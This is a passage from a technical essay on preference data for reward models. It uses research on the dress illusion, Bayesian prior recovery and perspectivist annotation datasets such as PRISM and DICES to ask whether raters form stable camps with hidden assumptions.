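Witzel, O'Regan and Hansmann-Roth (2017), in *The dress and individual differences in the perception of surface properties*, found a similar boundary with 500 people. They compared the dress with a jacket that had also divided viewers and with two versions of a photograph of another dress. Answers to these three pictures correlated with one another at 0.33 to 0.54, although the highest correlation was between the two versions of the same photograph. Answers to the famous dress did not correlate with answers to any of the three, and the largest correlation was 0.02 in absolute value.

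Vision scientists disagree about whether people hold a general assumption about light. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues proposed that some people generally assume bluish light and others yellowish light. To test this, Witzel and colleagues had 31 participants adjust an isolated disc until it looked grey, which shows what light a person treats as neutral when there is no scene to interpret. These settings had almost no correlation with how participants saw the dress (−0.02). When participants instead adjusted a version of the dress until it looked grey, the correlation was −0.38. Witzel and colleagues conclude that people may form the assumption when they see this particular photograph, to make sense of it. But a sample of 31 could not have detected an effect as weak as the link between late rising and artificial light in Wallisch's survey, so the evidence counts against a strong general assumption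 but doesn't rule out a weak one.

Another result from Witzel and colleagues suggests that people who see the dress the same way may share a general tendency to attribute more or less of what they see to lighting. Sixteen people from the dress experiment had also taken part in one on colour constancy, in which they matched the colour of an object across two pictures of a scene, one in yellowish light and one in bluish light. Their matches predicted how they saw the dress, with a correlation of 0.76. When both pictures had the same light, the correlation was 0.04. People who saw the dress as blue and black had allowed too much for the change in light, and those who saw white and gold had allowed too little, whichever way the light changed. A fixed expectation of blue or yellow light can't produce that pattern. Sixteen people are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that people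 who seem to share a belief may actually share a habit of reasoning.

These results are a reason not to assume that raters who form a camp on some items in preference data will do so on others. A rater who assumes a layperson asked a question about vaccines may assume a professional asked one about tax law. The same assumption connects people's responses to the Crocs and the sneaker, but researchers found that connection by testing it, and the equally natural guess that the dress would fit the same pattern was wrong.

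### How stable the percepts are

Wallisch and Karlovich's participants answered consistently within a short survey, which doesn't show that they would give the same answers a week later. Interpreting one picture a certain way may lead someone to interpret the next picture the same way.

Lafer-Sousa and colleagues retested 28 people in the laboratory after three to five days, and three of them (11%) described the dress differently the second time. If people had picked a description at random each time, in the proportions seen in the whole sample, about 16 would have changed. The differences between people were therefore mostly stable over several days, although with so few people the true rate of change could be from about 2% to 28%.

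Over longer periods the percept seems less fixed. Of the participants who already knew the photograph, 45% said that it had changed colour for them since they first saw it. Most people in Wallisch's first survey reported no change, and those who did report one had usually switched from white and gold to the dress's true colours. Learning the true colours may have changed what some of them saw. A rater's assumption can therefore be stable enough to produce the same answer a week later and still change with experience.

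The share of people who see each pair of colours also depends on how researchers present the picture. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found that enlarging the photograph led more people to see white and gold, while blurring it led more to see blue and black. In their main sample, 57% saw blue and black and 30% saw white and gold, almost the reverse of Wallisch's result. A 60–40 split on a preference item could likewise depend on page layout as well as on the raters.

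### Two camps or a continuum

Popular accounts of the dress describe two groups, but how many groups there are depends partly on the answers that researchers allow.

| Study | People | How they answered | White and gold | Blue and black | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallisch, first run | 8,084 | Chose a colour pair from a list | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| Wallisch, second run | 5,333 | Chose a colour pair from a list | 56% | 31% | 13% |
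| Lafer-Sousa and colleagues | 1,401 | Own words, sorted by the researchers | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| Witzel and colleagues | 31 | Named each part of the dress separately | 34% | 25% | 41% |

When people named the colours of the dress's body and lace separately, 41% gave a combination other than white and gold or blue and black, most often blue and gold. Feitosa-Santana, Lutze and colleagues (2018) similarly found that 31% of 52 young observers named some other combination, in *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests*. Letting people answer in their own words doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because someone has to sort the answers into categories. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues, for example, counted "gray, brown" as white and gold.

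Wallisch accepts that a forced choice can turn any continuous range of percepts into two apparent groups. To avoid this, Lafer-Sousa and colleagues had people match the dress's colours using a full range of colours. The matches peaked at three combinations: white and gold, blue and black, and blue and brown. This suggests real clusters, but three rather than two. However, Witzel and colleagues cite the same study, among others, as evidence that the differences are continuous.

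Retesting people with the same forced choice doesn't show whether they fall into separate groups. Suppose that people's percepts form a single bell curve, and that a survey splits them at the centre into "white" and "blue". If people's positions on two occasions correlate at 0.94, 11% will change their answer, which is the rate that Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found. The labels would be highly repeatable even though there were no separate groups. Most of those who changed their answer would be near the centre, and their percepts would have barely moved.

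This mistake is especially easy to make with preference data, because developers often reduce a graded rating to a win for A or B. In the vaccine example, every rater clearly belongs to one of two camps. Real raters might put the chance that the reader is a layperson anywhere from 10% to 90%, with many near the middle, and their votes on that item could still split 58% to 42%. A reward model with two camps would then exaggerate the differences between raters who nearly agree. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to know how strongly each rater leans, which requires either graded answers or many choices from the same person (see "Recovering a person's hidden prior from their choices").

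## Recovering a person's hidden prior from their choices

A person's choices can reveal an assumption they could not describe. Researchers model how a given prior would lead someone to choose, then find the prior that best explains the person's actual choices. This is called an inverse problem because the researcher infers a cause from its effects.

### From a prior to choices and back

The vaccine raters show how this could work for preference data. In odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that the asker is a lay reader by how much likelier a lay reader is than a student to write the prompt. The nurse's prior of 70% gives odds of 7 to 3. If both raters care equally about the two kinds of reader, she picks the plain response until a prompt is more than 2.3 times as likely to come from a student. The tutor's prior of 20% gives odds of 1 to 4, so the tutor picks the technical response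 until a prompt is more than four times as likely to come from a lay reader. A developer could show both raters prompts that range from clearly lay to clearly expert, find where each rater switches, and calculate their priors from the switching points. Raters sometimes choose by mistake, so the developer would need many choices from each one to locate the switching point.

Manning, Naecker and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data*, set out the version that vision scientists use. An observer takes a noisy measurement of something, combines it with a prior, and gives the answer with the lowest expected loss. The loss function states how costly each possible error is to the observer. If the noise and the prior both follow bell curves, the best estimate is a weighted average:

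estimate = w × measurement + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

A researcher can recover the prior from just the true values and the person's estimates. Suppose someone judges the speed of moving objects, and a line fitted through their estimates has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 1. The slope is w, so the prior mean is the intercept divided by 1 − w, which is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. If the estimates scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1.6, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.6 / 0.8 = 2. The formula for w then gives the prior a standard deviation of 4.

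This calculation works because it assumes a simple shape for the prior. Manning and colleagues warn that a model with no constraint on the prior's shape can explain any bias. A prior's fit to the choices it was estimated from is therefore weak evidence that the person holds that prior. The evidence is much stronger if the same prior also predicts what the person does in a different task.

### Priors over faces

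Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations*, ran that test with ten people and two tasks involving faces. They named their method after medical tomography, which reconstructs a complicated structure from many simple measurements.

They first represented each face as a point on a plane, using two numbers that captured the main ways faces differed in a large set of three-dimensional scans. A person's prior assigned a probability to each point, which was high where the person expected familiar faces to lie.

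In the familiarity task, people saw two faces and picked the more familiar one. The model assumed that they made a noisy comparison of their prior's height at the two points. In the odd-one-out task, people saw three faces and picked the one that looked most different. On 90% of these trials the three faces were equally far apart on the map, so distance alone couldn't determine the choice. The model assumed that people tried to work out which two images were noisy views of a single face. A small difference between two images probably means two different faces where a person expects many faces, but is more likely to be noise where they expect few. The odd one out therefore tends to come from a part of the map where the person's prior is high.

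Houlsby and colleagues then applied Bayes' rule again, this time to make inferences about the person rather than the faces. They began with a broad range of possible priors and noise levels and calculated which made the person's answers most probable. They did this separately for each task.

The recovered priors were intricate, often had more than one peak, and varied greatly from person to person. But one person's priors from the two tasks resembled each other more than different people's priors from the same task did. The difference was very clear against other people's familiarity priors (p = 0.00005) and marginal against their odd-one-out priors (p = 0.047).

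When a trial was repeated, people gave the same answer 76% of the time in the familiarity task (chance is 50%) and 62% of the time in the odd-one-out task (chance is 33%). This inconsistency limits how well any model can predict their choices. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give the same answer twice 76% of the time, so the best possible accuracy in the familiarity task is about 86%. Predictions for new familiarity trials came close to this limit. More consistent people also had more similar priors across the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.69, which suggests that some of the mismatch between tasks came from noisy answers.

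Most importantly, a prior from either task predicted choices in the other well above chance. Priors from the familiarity task predicted odd-one-out choices about as well as priors from the odd-one-out task did. Ten people are too few to show that the two were equally good, but a habit of answering familiarity questions a certain way would not have predicted odd-one-out choices above chance.

Houlsby and colleagues also tested simpler explanations. A model that assumed people picked the most familiar or least familiar face as the odd one out sometimes predicted little better than chance. Replacing each prior with a single smooth peak with the same centre and spread also made predictions worse, so the finer detail was real. A general-purpose classifier trained directly on each person's answers predicted familiarity choices less well than the prior-based model, and it could not use answers from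 one task to predict choices in another. A reward model that learns each rater's past choices without representing what the rater assumed could have the same limitation.

The researchers suggest that their method could also recover more abstract priors, such as moral beliefs, from questionnaires. The method would be harder to apply to preference data than to faces, because two numbers cannot describe a prompt, and someone would have to model how a rater's assumption about the asker affects each kind of judgment.

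### How repeatable measured priors are

A prior that carries over between tasks on one day might still be different two weeks later. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* (Granwald, Dayan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with beliefs about success instead of perception. In the study, 279 people played two online games. In one, a robber demanded the player's tips, and the player could hand them over or pay to fight. In the other, a factory machine was failing, and the player could let it break or pay to try to repair it. Players did not know the chance of success, which differed for each robber and machine.

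The model assumed that people act when the believed chance of success times the amount at stake exceeds the cost. Someone who gives up 100 points instead of paying 40 to fight must think they have less than a 40% chance of winning. Because the amounts varied, a series of choices could identify the believed chance. A model with one prior for both games fitted most people's choices better than one with a separate prior for each.

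Estimates from the two games matched only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.36 in the first block of trials and 0.56 in the second. Using a person's estimate from one game as the prediction for the other was less accurate than guessing the group average. The ranking of people by optimism was therefore more consistent across the games than the estimated level of each person's optimism.

Granwald and colleagues retested 101 of the players after about 16 days. They estimated the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people (the intraclass correlation). This share was about 0.75 for the average believed chance of success and 0.65 for the spread of that belief.

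Three smaller perception studies found a similar level of stability in their main measures, along with some much weaker results:

- Goodwin, Hester and Garrido (2023), in *Temporal stability of Bayesian belief updating in perceptual decision-making*, had people guess where a coin had fallen into a pond. People could use the splashes they saw and what they had learned about the thrower's aim.
- Pálffy, Farkas and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-modal auditory priors drive the perception of bistable visual stimuli*, showed dots that could appear to turn either way, after sounds and moving discs that hinted at a direction.
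- Trübutschek and Melloni (2023), in *Stable perceptual phenotype of the magnitude of history biases*, measured how far the tilt of the previous image pulled people's judgments of the current one.

| Study | People retested | Average gap | What was measured | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granwald and colleagues | 101 | 16 days | Average believed chance of success | ICC 0.75 |
| | | | Spread of that belief | ICC 0.65 |
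| Goodwin and colleagues | 37 | 14 days | Reliance on the splashes over the prior | ICC 0.73 |
| | | | Width of the prior | ICC 0.67 |
| | | | Noise in judging the splashes | ICC 0.36 |
| Pálffy and colleagues | 27 | 7 days | Median across measures | ICC 0.83 |
| | | | Following sound over sight, without two outliers | ICC 0.39 |
| | | | Extra errors after misleading hints | ICC 0.24 |
| Trübutschek and Melloni | 41 | 4 days | Strength of the pull from the last image | r = 0.50 |
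| | up to 27 | | Range of tilts over which the pull acts | r = 0.02 |

Pálffy and colleagues' figures look better than the others partly because they measure the reliability of a two-session average. Their median of 0.83 corresponds to about 0.71 for a single session. The two outliers passed the researchers' quality checks and behaved consistently in both sessions, so removing them may have hidden a real difference between people.

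A coefficient of 0.75 is good enough for comparing groups but too low to classify many individuals reliably. If scores followed a bell curve and a developer split raters at the median, about 23% would land in the other half on a retest. With a coefficient of 0.36, about 38% would, compared with 50% for pure noise. A developer who wants to assign individual raters to groups would need more choices from each person or a better task.

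*Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science* likewise finds that repeatability varies widely between tasks and between measures from the same task. It notes that researchers designed many of these tasks to minimise differences between people. Preference datasets can have the same problem when their makers discard the items raters disagree about most.

A repeatable prior can still come from experience. *Classification images for aerial images capture visual expertise for binocular disparity* compared novices with experts who were used to aerial images lit from below. The experts tended less to assume that light comes from above, and some tended to assume that it comes from below. The sample was small and the result only just significant (p = 0.042, one-tailed), but it fits the idea that a nurse and a tutor might acquire different assumptions at work.

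The stability of a prior also doesn't show how widely it applies. Goodwin and colleagues cite a study by Tulver and colleagues that found no general tendency to rely on priors across four visual illusions. Similarly, how people saw the Crocs barely predicted how they saw the dress.

### A stable measurement can mix belief with value

A high ICC doesn't show that the measured quantity is a prior. In Goodwin and colleagues' data, the inferred width of the prior changed with how widely the splashes were scattered, even though the scatter had nothing to do with the thrower's aim. In the robber game, someone who especially hates losing a fight will give in more often, just as a pessimist would. The model would classify both as pessimists, and would probably do so again two weeks later.

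Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026) worked out when this confusion can be avoided in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. They studied estimation tasks, in which a person reports a continuous quantity such as the tilt of a line. Their model has three unknowns: the prior, the loss function, and how precisely the senses register each tilt. The loss is the size of the error raised to a power k, so a larger k penalizes large errors more heavily.

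Precision is the easiest of the three to recover. Where the senses are precise, people give clearly different answers to slightly different tilts. If the loss function is also known, researchers can infer the prior from how far people's answers shift towards the tilts they consider more probable.

The difficulty arises when the loss function is unknown and every trial has the same small amount of sensory noise. Two people then behave identically if their priors and exponents are related by

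prior₂ ∝ prior₁ × J^((k₂ − k₁)/4)

where J, the Fisher information, measures precision at each tilt. Suppose J is four times as high for vertical and horizontal lines as for diagonal ones. A person with a flat prior and k = 2 will give the same answers as a person with k = 4 who expects vertical and horizontal lines twice as often as diagonals. In simulations, even 40,000 trials at one noise level did not always reveal the correct loss function. The prior is safe only if precision is the same everywhere, because J then multiplies the whole prior by a constant.

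The usual solution is to vary the noise, for example by showing some lines briefly and others for longer. As the noise grows, the bias often changes differently under different combinations of prior and loss. Hahn and colleagues prove that two distinct, small noise levels are enough for almost all models, even if the experimenter doesn't know how large they are. Their simulations suggest that going from one noise level to four can help more than doubling the number of trials does.

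They also checked this on data from de Gardelle and colleagues, who showed people tilted patterns for between 20 milliseconds and one second. With 2,000 trials from a single duration, the best and worst loss functions generally differed by less than 5 units of log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits. With 2,000 trials from two very different durations, the difference could exceed 20.

Some models remain unidentifiable no matter how many noise levels there are. They are rare in a mathematical sense, but one of them is a standard account of how people judge durations and other magnitudes. It assumes that errors grow in proportion to the magnitude being judged and that the prior is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. In simulations of that case, giving the simulated participants a new prior by first exposing them to a different mix of durations helped identify the model, but adding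 noise levels did not.

These theorems don't apply directly to preference data, because they cover estimation, not pairwise choices. Hahn and colleagues sketch an extension to perceptual tasks in which people compare two stimuli, though it would need two or three noise levels and possibly more trials. They exclude discrete hidden variables, such as whether an asker is a lay reader or a student. They also leave asymmetric losses to future work, but a rater may well think that confusing a lay reader is worse than teaching a student too little.

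### Belief and stakes in a rater's choice

A rater's choice on the vaccine item depends, as before, on both belief and stakes. If p is the believed chance of a lay reader, g_L is what the rater thinks a lay reader gains from A, and g_S is what a student gains from B, the rater picks A when

p × g_L > (1 − p) × g_S

Suppose Ana believes that 80% of askers are lay readers and gives both gains a weight of 1. Ben believes that 50% are lay readers, but he gives the lay reader's gain a weight of 4 and the student's a weight of 1. The left and right sides are then 0.8 and 0.2 for Ana, and 2 and 0.5 for Ben. The ratio is 4 for each of them, so both pick A.

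We couldn't tell them apart by their slips either. The units for the stakes are arbitrary, so we can rescale Ben's 4 and 1 to 1.6 and 0.4. His two sides then become 0.8 and 0.2, the same as Ana's.

Economists have long known this general problem. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains that any belief can fit the same choices if the stakes are rescaled to compensate. A model with equal stakes might therefore predict every choice correctly and still give the wrong belief. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) gives the example of a wife whose husband may not recover. Using data beyond her choices, it concludes that she gives one outcome a 10% chance but has 81 times as much at stake in it as in the other. An observer who assumed equal stakes would have inferred a belief of 90%, because her choices reflect odds of 0.1 × 81 to 0.9, or 9 to 1.

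*Belief identification by proxy* (2023) notes that assuming equal stakes makes no difference if the aim is only to predict choices. A reward model that only has to reproduce Ana's and Ben's votes on such items can therefore treat them as the same person. The difference between them matters when a developer knows something the raters don't. For example, if only 30% of the people who send the prompt are lay readers, B is the better response by Ana's values, but A is still better by Ben's.

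The table shows which changes to the item would separate them. Each entry gives the ratio of the two sides and the resulting choice.

| What the rater sees or learns | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | 4, picks A | 4, picks A |
| Wording three times as likely from a student | 1.33, picks A | 1.33, picks A |
| Wording five times as likely from a student | 0.8, picks B | 0.8, picks B |
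| Half of the askers are lay readers | 1, indifferent | 4, picks A |
| 30% of the askers are lay readers | 0.43, picks B | 1.71, picks A |
| The asker is a student | 0, picks B | 0, picks B |

Unlike varying the noise level in vision experiments, adding clues to the prompt doesn't separate belief from value, because a clue multiplies both raters' ratios by the same amount. The method described earlier for the nurse and the tutor therefore works only if we know their stakes. Otherwise, the switching point gives us only the product of the prior odds and the stakes ratio, however many prompts the raters see.

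Stating the share of lay readers separates a rater's belief from the stakes, because it replaces the belief with a known number. Ana switches to A when the stated share passes 50%, and Ben when it passes 20%. The switching point is g_S / (g_L + g_S), so it gives the ratio of the stakes, g_L / g_S. The developer can then return to the ordinary prompts, where the raters used their own beliefs, and divide by that ratio. For Ana, 4 divided by a stakes ratio of 1 gives odds of 4 to 1 that the reader is lay, or 80%. For Ben, 4 divided by a ratio of 4 gives even odds.

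Telling raters who is asking removes too much uncertainty to reveal their priors, since Ana and Ben both pick A for a lay reader and B for a student. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) makes the more general point that decisions under uncertainty show how a person weighs one kind of error against another, because they reveal the probability at which the person switches from one choice to the other.

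In longer tasks, the structure of a person's choices can sometimes separate their goals from their beliefs, even if they state no probabilities. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who compares short recordings of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. If they wrongly believe that the left edge connects to the right edge, where the treasure is, they may prefer a recording that ends with the robot at the left edge. A model that assumes they understand the grid will infer that they value the left edge for its own sake.

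Marklund and Van Roy instead score each recording by the rewards along the way plus the person's estimate of what will follow from the final position. The rewards count at every step, while the estimate counts only at the end, so comparing many recordings can separate the two. They prove that this method recovers the person's goals even when the person's beliefs are wrong, if the person's choices meet certain consistency conditions. Comparing two single responses to the vaccine prompt can't separate the belief from the stakes, because the two always appear multiplied together.

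The stated-share method can fail because raters may not fully believe the figure. Suppose Ana moves only halfway from her own estimate of 80% to the stated share. When the developer states 20%, she assumes 50%, so she switches at the same point as Ben and appears to share his values. To catch this, the developer could ask raters, after they choose, what share of the askers they think are lay readers.

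## Collecting and keeping each rater's judgments

To recover a rater's prior, a developer needs many choices identified as coming from that rater. Datasets that store only majority votes don't show which rater made which choice. Perspectivist annotation keeps each rater's own label instead of reducing the labels to one correct answer.

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, make the general case for keeping each rater's judgments. They argue that a majority vote goes wrong when an item is ambiguous or so hard that most raters get it wrong. They extend this argument to fields that people think of as objective, citing a kappa of only 0.25 for agreement between pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides. In their weak version of perspectivism, developers collect many labels per item but still reduce them to one. In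 the strong version, developers keep all the labels through training and testing.

Developers can store the share of raters who gave each label, so that the vaccine item becomes "58% A, 42% B", or they can store which rater gave which label. Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, used the first form. They trained two language models on four datasets, including ones on hate speech and irony, using either majority labels or label distributions. Training on distributions brought the models' predictions closer to the real spread of human labels on every dataset. On hate speech it also raised macro-F1, an accuracy score that counts rare and common labels equally, from about 48 to over 70. That gain is less impressive than it looks, because a model that never flagged hate speech would also score about 48.

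### Why label shares hide camps

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a plain answer on the vaccine item and 40% prefer a technical one, and an item about inflation has the same 60–40 split. Each rater may have preferred the same style both times, or the two splits may be unrelated.

| Raters who prefer | Same people on each side | Independent splits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain on both | 60% | 36% |
| Plain on vaccines, technical on inflation | 0% | 24% |
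| Technical on vaccines, plain on inflation | 0% | 24% |
| Technical on both | 40% | 16% |

If a dataset records only the share of raters who chose each label, it shows 60–40 for both questions in either case, however many raters took part. A developer needs each rater's own labels to fill in the four cells. In the first column, a rater's answer on vaccines determines their answer on inflation, as it would if the raters formed two camps. In the second column, the two answers are independent.

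Slips weaken the pattern but don't remove it. With the running example's slip rate of 10%, two camps would produce cells of 49%, 9%, 9% and 33%, whereas independent answers with the same totals would produce 34%, 24%, 24% and 18%. With two camps, the correlation between the two items would be 0.63, and about 20 raters who judged both would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take about 200 such raters.

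A correlation between items doesn't show what caused it. Shared values or a shared reading of "helpful" would produce one, and so would a habit of clicking the left-hand response, unless the developer shuffles the order of the responses.

### How three datasets are built

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each filled in a survey and then held about six conversations with chatbots, some about their values or a controversial subject and some about anything they liked. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a response good.

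*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Raters judged whether the chatbot's last reply was harmful, biased or otherwise unsafe. The larger part of the dataset has 990 conversations, each rated by 60 to 70 people. The smaller part, DICES-350, has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 people.

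*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the Learning With Disagreements shared task, a recurring competition for systems that learn from split labels. For its four datasets, raters had judged whether a reply was sarcastic, whether a reply was ironic, whether two questions were paraphrases, and whether one statement followed from another. Competitors could predict the distribution of labels for each item, each rater's label, or both.

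| | PRISM | DICES-350 | 2025 shared task (sarcasm, irony, paraphrase, inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 123, of whom 104 passed quality checks | 872, 506, 4, 4 |
| Items | 8,011 conversations | 350 conversations | 7,036, 18,778, 500, 500 |
| Items per rater | About 5 | 350 | About 37, 186, 500, 500 |
| Overlap between raters | Little | Complete | Partial for the first two, near complete for the others |
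| Alternatives to a firm choice | Equal scores | "Unsure" | Several labels at once (inference only) |
| Reasons | Ratings of possible reasons, and free text | Which safety questions got a "Yes" | Written explanations (paraphrase and inference) |
| Demographics | Ten questions | Age, gender, ethnicity | Age and gender, plus others for all but sarcasm |

### Design choices and their costs

All three collections give each rater a code that links their answers. The code is more useful if it lasts beyond the first session. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) re-recruited 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study and linked their new answers to the old ones. A developer who can return to the same raters can ask them to judge an item again, or ask what they had assumed. This requires someone to keep a way to contact each rater and obtain consent to link the data.

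Overlap matters as much as identity, because the four-cell table needs raters who judged both items. PRISM has little overlap because participants wrote their own prompts. It does contain clusters of near-identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists, and people's preferences still differed within these clusters. But these chance matches rarely put the same people together on a second item. In DICES-350, a developer could fill in the table for any of the 61,075 possible pairs of conversations. But the dataset covers only 350 conversations, and rating them all took each rater nearly 12 hours at the median pace of two minutes per conversation.

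In ordinary preference data, too few items share raters for this. If MultiPref's 189 raters were assigned at random, four to an item, two given items would share 0.08 raters on average, so most pairs of items would have no rater in common. With the same budget of about 40,000 judgments, a developer could have 100 raters judge the same 100 items and still collect four judgments on each of 7,500 other items.

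How many items each rater should judge depends on how often a given hidden prior affects the judgment. If the preferred response to every item depended on who is asking, three answers would place a rater in the right group 97% of the time, assuming a slip rate of 10%. But judging by Zhang and colleagues' figures for MultiPref, only about one item in 26 divides raters and has responses that assume different levels of expertise. A rater would have to judge nearly 80 ordinary items to meet three of them. Raters could judge fewer items if the shared set were filled with ones chosen because they leave the reader unspecified.

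Rating forms that force a choice record indifference and doubt as preferences. Basile and colleagues recommend a "none of these" option and a question about the rater's confidence. DICES offered "Unsure" on its safety questions, and about 6% of its overall ratings were "Unsure". Forms for collecting preferences need two such options, because "these are equally good" and "I can't say without knowing who is asking" are different answers, and only the second shows that the prompt left something out. Raters in a hurry can use either option to avoid deciding, and the standard Bradley-Terry loss doesn't account for either answer. PRISM's slider allows ties and records how strongly a person prefers one response, although Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is more demanding and adds some noise (see "Testing whether a disagreement is stable or noise").

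Written reasons can reveal an assumption directly, for example if a rater writes that a response is "too technical for a worried parent". In the shared task, the three best systems for predicting individual raters on the paraphrase and inference data all used the raters' explanations. But reasons take time to write, and raters can only report what they noticed.

The more a dataset records about each rater, the easier it is to identify them. PRISM replaced names with codes, checked the text for personal details, let people decline demographic questions and banned attempts to identify anyone. It still warns that privacy risks remain, since the conversations touch on religion, politics and family. A persistent code adds to the risk by linking everything one person said.

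### How well models predict individual raters

If raters differ in stable ways, a model given the rater's identity should predict labels better than one given only the text. Xu and Jurgens describe a 2022 design by Davani and colleagues, in which a shared network processes the text and a separate output predicts each rater's label. Jury Learning, by Gordon and colleagues in the same year, predicted individual votes from the text, the rater's identity and their demographics, so that a developer could choose the make-up of a jury and see its predicted vote. Separate outputs become impractical with thousands of raters who each give few labels, so later systems represent each rater as a list of learned numbers inside one shared model, as some reward models now do (see "Building a reward model that represents the groups").

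In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured how much a rater's identity helps a model predict labels. They trained a language model on five tasks, including politeness and offensiveness, and gave it either the text alone or the text with a code identifying the rater. The code improved predictions on every task, and it helped most with predicting the distribution of labels on items that divided raters. It made almost no difference for raters absent from the training data, as expected, since a new code carries no information.

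In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) trained models on half of the raters in each dataset and tested them on the other half. Showing the model some of a new rater's earlier answers improved its predictions on all four of the large datasets. The researchers also had a language model condense those answers into a short description of the person's values, which kept over 70% of the useful information. Developers can read these descriptions, but the descriptions may misstate why a rater answered as they did. For example, a rater who always assumes a lay reader might be described as someone who "values simplicity", because the language model was asked for values.

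The gains from these methods vary widely. The table gives the shared task's results for predicting individual labels. For irony and inference, the error is roughly the share of labels predicted wrongly. For the other two, it is the average distance from the true label as a share of the scale.

| Dataset | Raters | Error if always predicting the commonest label | Error of the best system |
|---|---|---|---|
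| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Irony | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Inference | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

On the irony dataset, only the winning team significantly beat the simple baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that its large number of raters made it hard. The two datasets with the largest gains had only four raters each, who had labelled hundreds of items and explained their labels, so these results are weak evidence about a typical pool of crowdworkers. The overall winner found that examples of a rater's past labels produced large gains. The three best systems predicted the distribution of labels for each item by first predicting individual raters' labels. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new raters.

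The nearest test with real chatbot users, *PRISM-X*, was less encouraging. Returning participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred a model trained on their own earlier ratings to an untuned one, but only slightly preferred it to a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings. This is weak evidence against camps because each person had supplied only a handful of conversations. Participants had also chosen their own subjects, so the pooled model could learn what people who raise a given subject tend to like.

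Models also predict some raters better than others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English-language datasets and compared the errors for different raters within each dataset. Raters who disagreed more with others were harder to predict. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement was associated with an increase in squared error of 0.025 times the squared range of the scale, or 0.4 squared points on a five-point scale. The number of labels a rater had supplied made no significant difference.

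The researchers interpret this as a bias against people with unpopular opinions. It could also reflect carelessness, since careless raters disagree with others too and no algorithm can predict random clicks. The researchers' measure of disagreement cannot distinguish careless raters from careful ones with unpopular opinions. On the vaccine item, a careful rater in the minority student camp would disagree with a randomly chosen rater 56% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who clicked at random.

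Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset makers who want accurate predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement. This could backfire when raters disagree because of hidden priors. An instruction to assume a lay reader would make raters agree on the vaccine item, but only by replacing their guesses with the developer's.

### What demographics add

Demographics such as age, gender and ethnicity mostly explain little of the variation in raters' labels, so collecting them, though inexpensive, is usually a weak way to find camps of raters who share assumptions. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) found that such traits accounted for 1.4% to 10.6% of the variation in ten datasets of subjective judgments, but over 70% in a US election survey. Sorensen and colleagues likewise found that demographics gave small gains on most of their datasets and a large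 one on political opinions, where the traits included party affiliation.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics improved their model's predictions for known raters, but mainly for those whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. The model was using the combination to identify individual raters. Predictions did not improve consistently for raters with common combinations, and barely improved for new raters. Unique combinations are also a privacy risk, because they may identify raters to anyone who downloads the data.

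However, one team in the shared task found that nationality and ethnicity improved its system. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics predicted labels better than rater codes did. Xu and Jurgens conclude that the effect of demographics depends on the task and is strongest for socially charged subjects such as toxicity.

Camps can exist even when demographic effects are weak. In the running example, a rater's camp accounts for 63% of the variation in votes on the vaccine item. A trait that correlated with camp at 0.3 would account for only about 6% of the variation, well within the range found in the ten datasets. Gender similarly predicted poorly how people saw the dress. For the vaccine item, asking whether a rater explains things to patients or to students would probably be more useful than asking their age.

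Asking a language model to answer as a member of some group is a poor substitute for recruiting people from that group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 models on judging politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. With no demographic profile in the prompt, the models' judgments were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. Adding a profile tended to move the models' judgments towards those of majority groups and away from those of minority groups.

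Demographics are still useful for deciding whom to recruit. Kirk and colleagues simulated having groups of 100 US participants choose one chatbot for everyone. An all-white group's choice suited the US sample as a whole at least as well as a representative group's choice, but it suited non-white participants less well.

### Whether keeping every label keeps the mistakes

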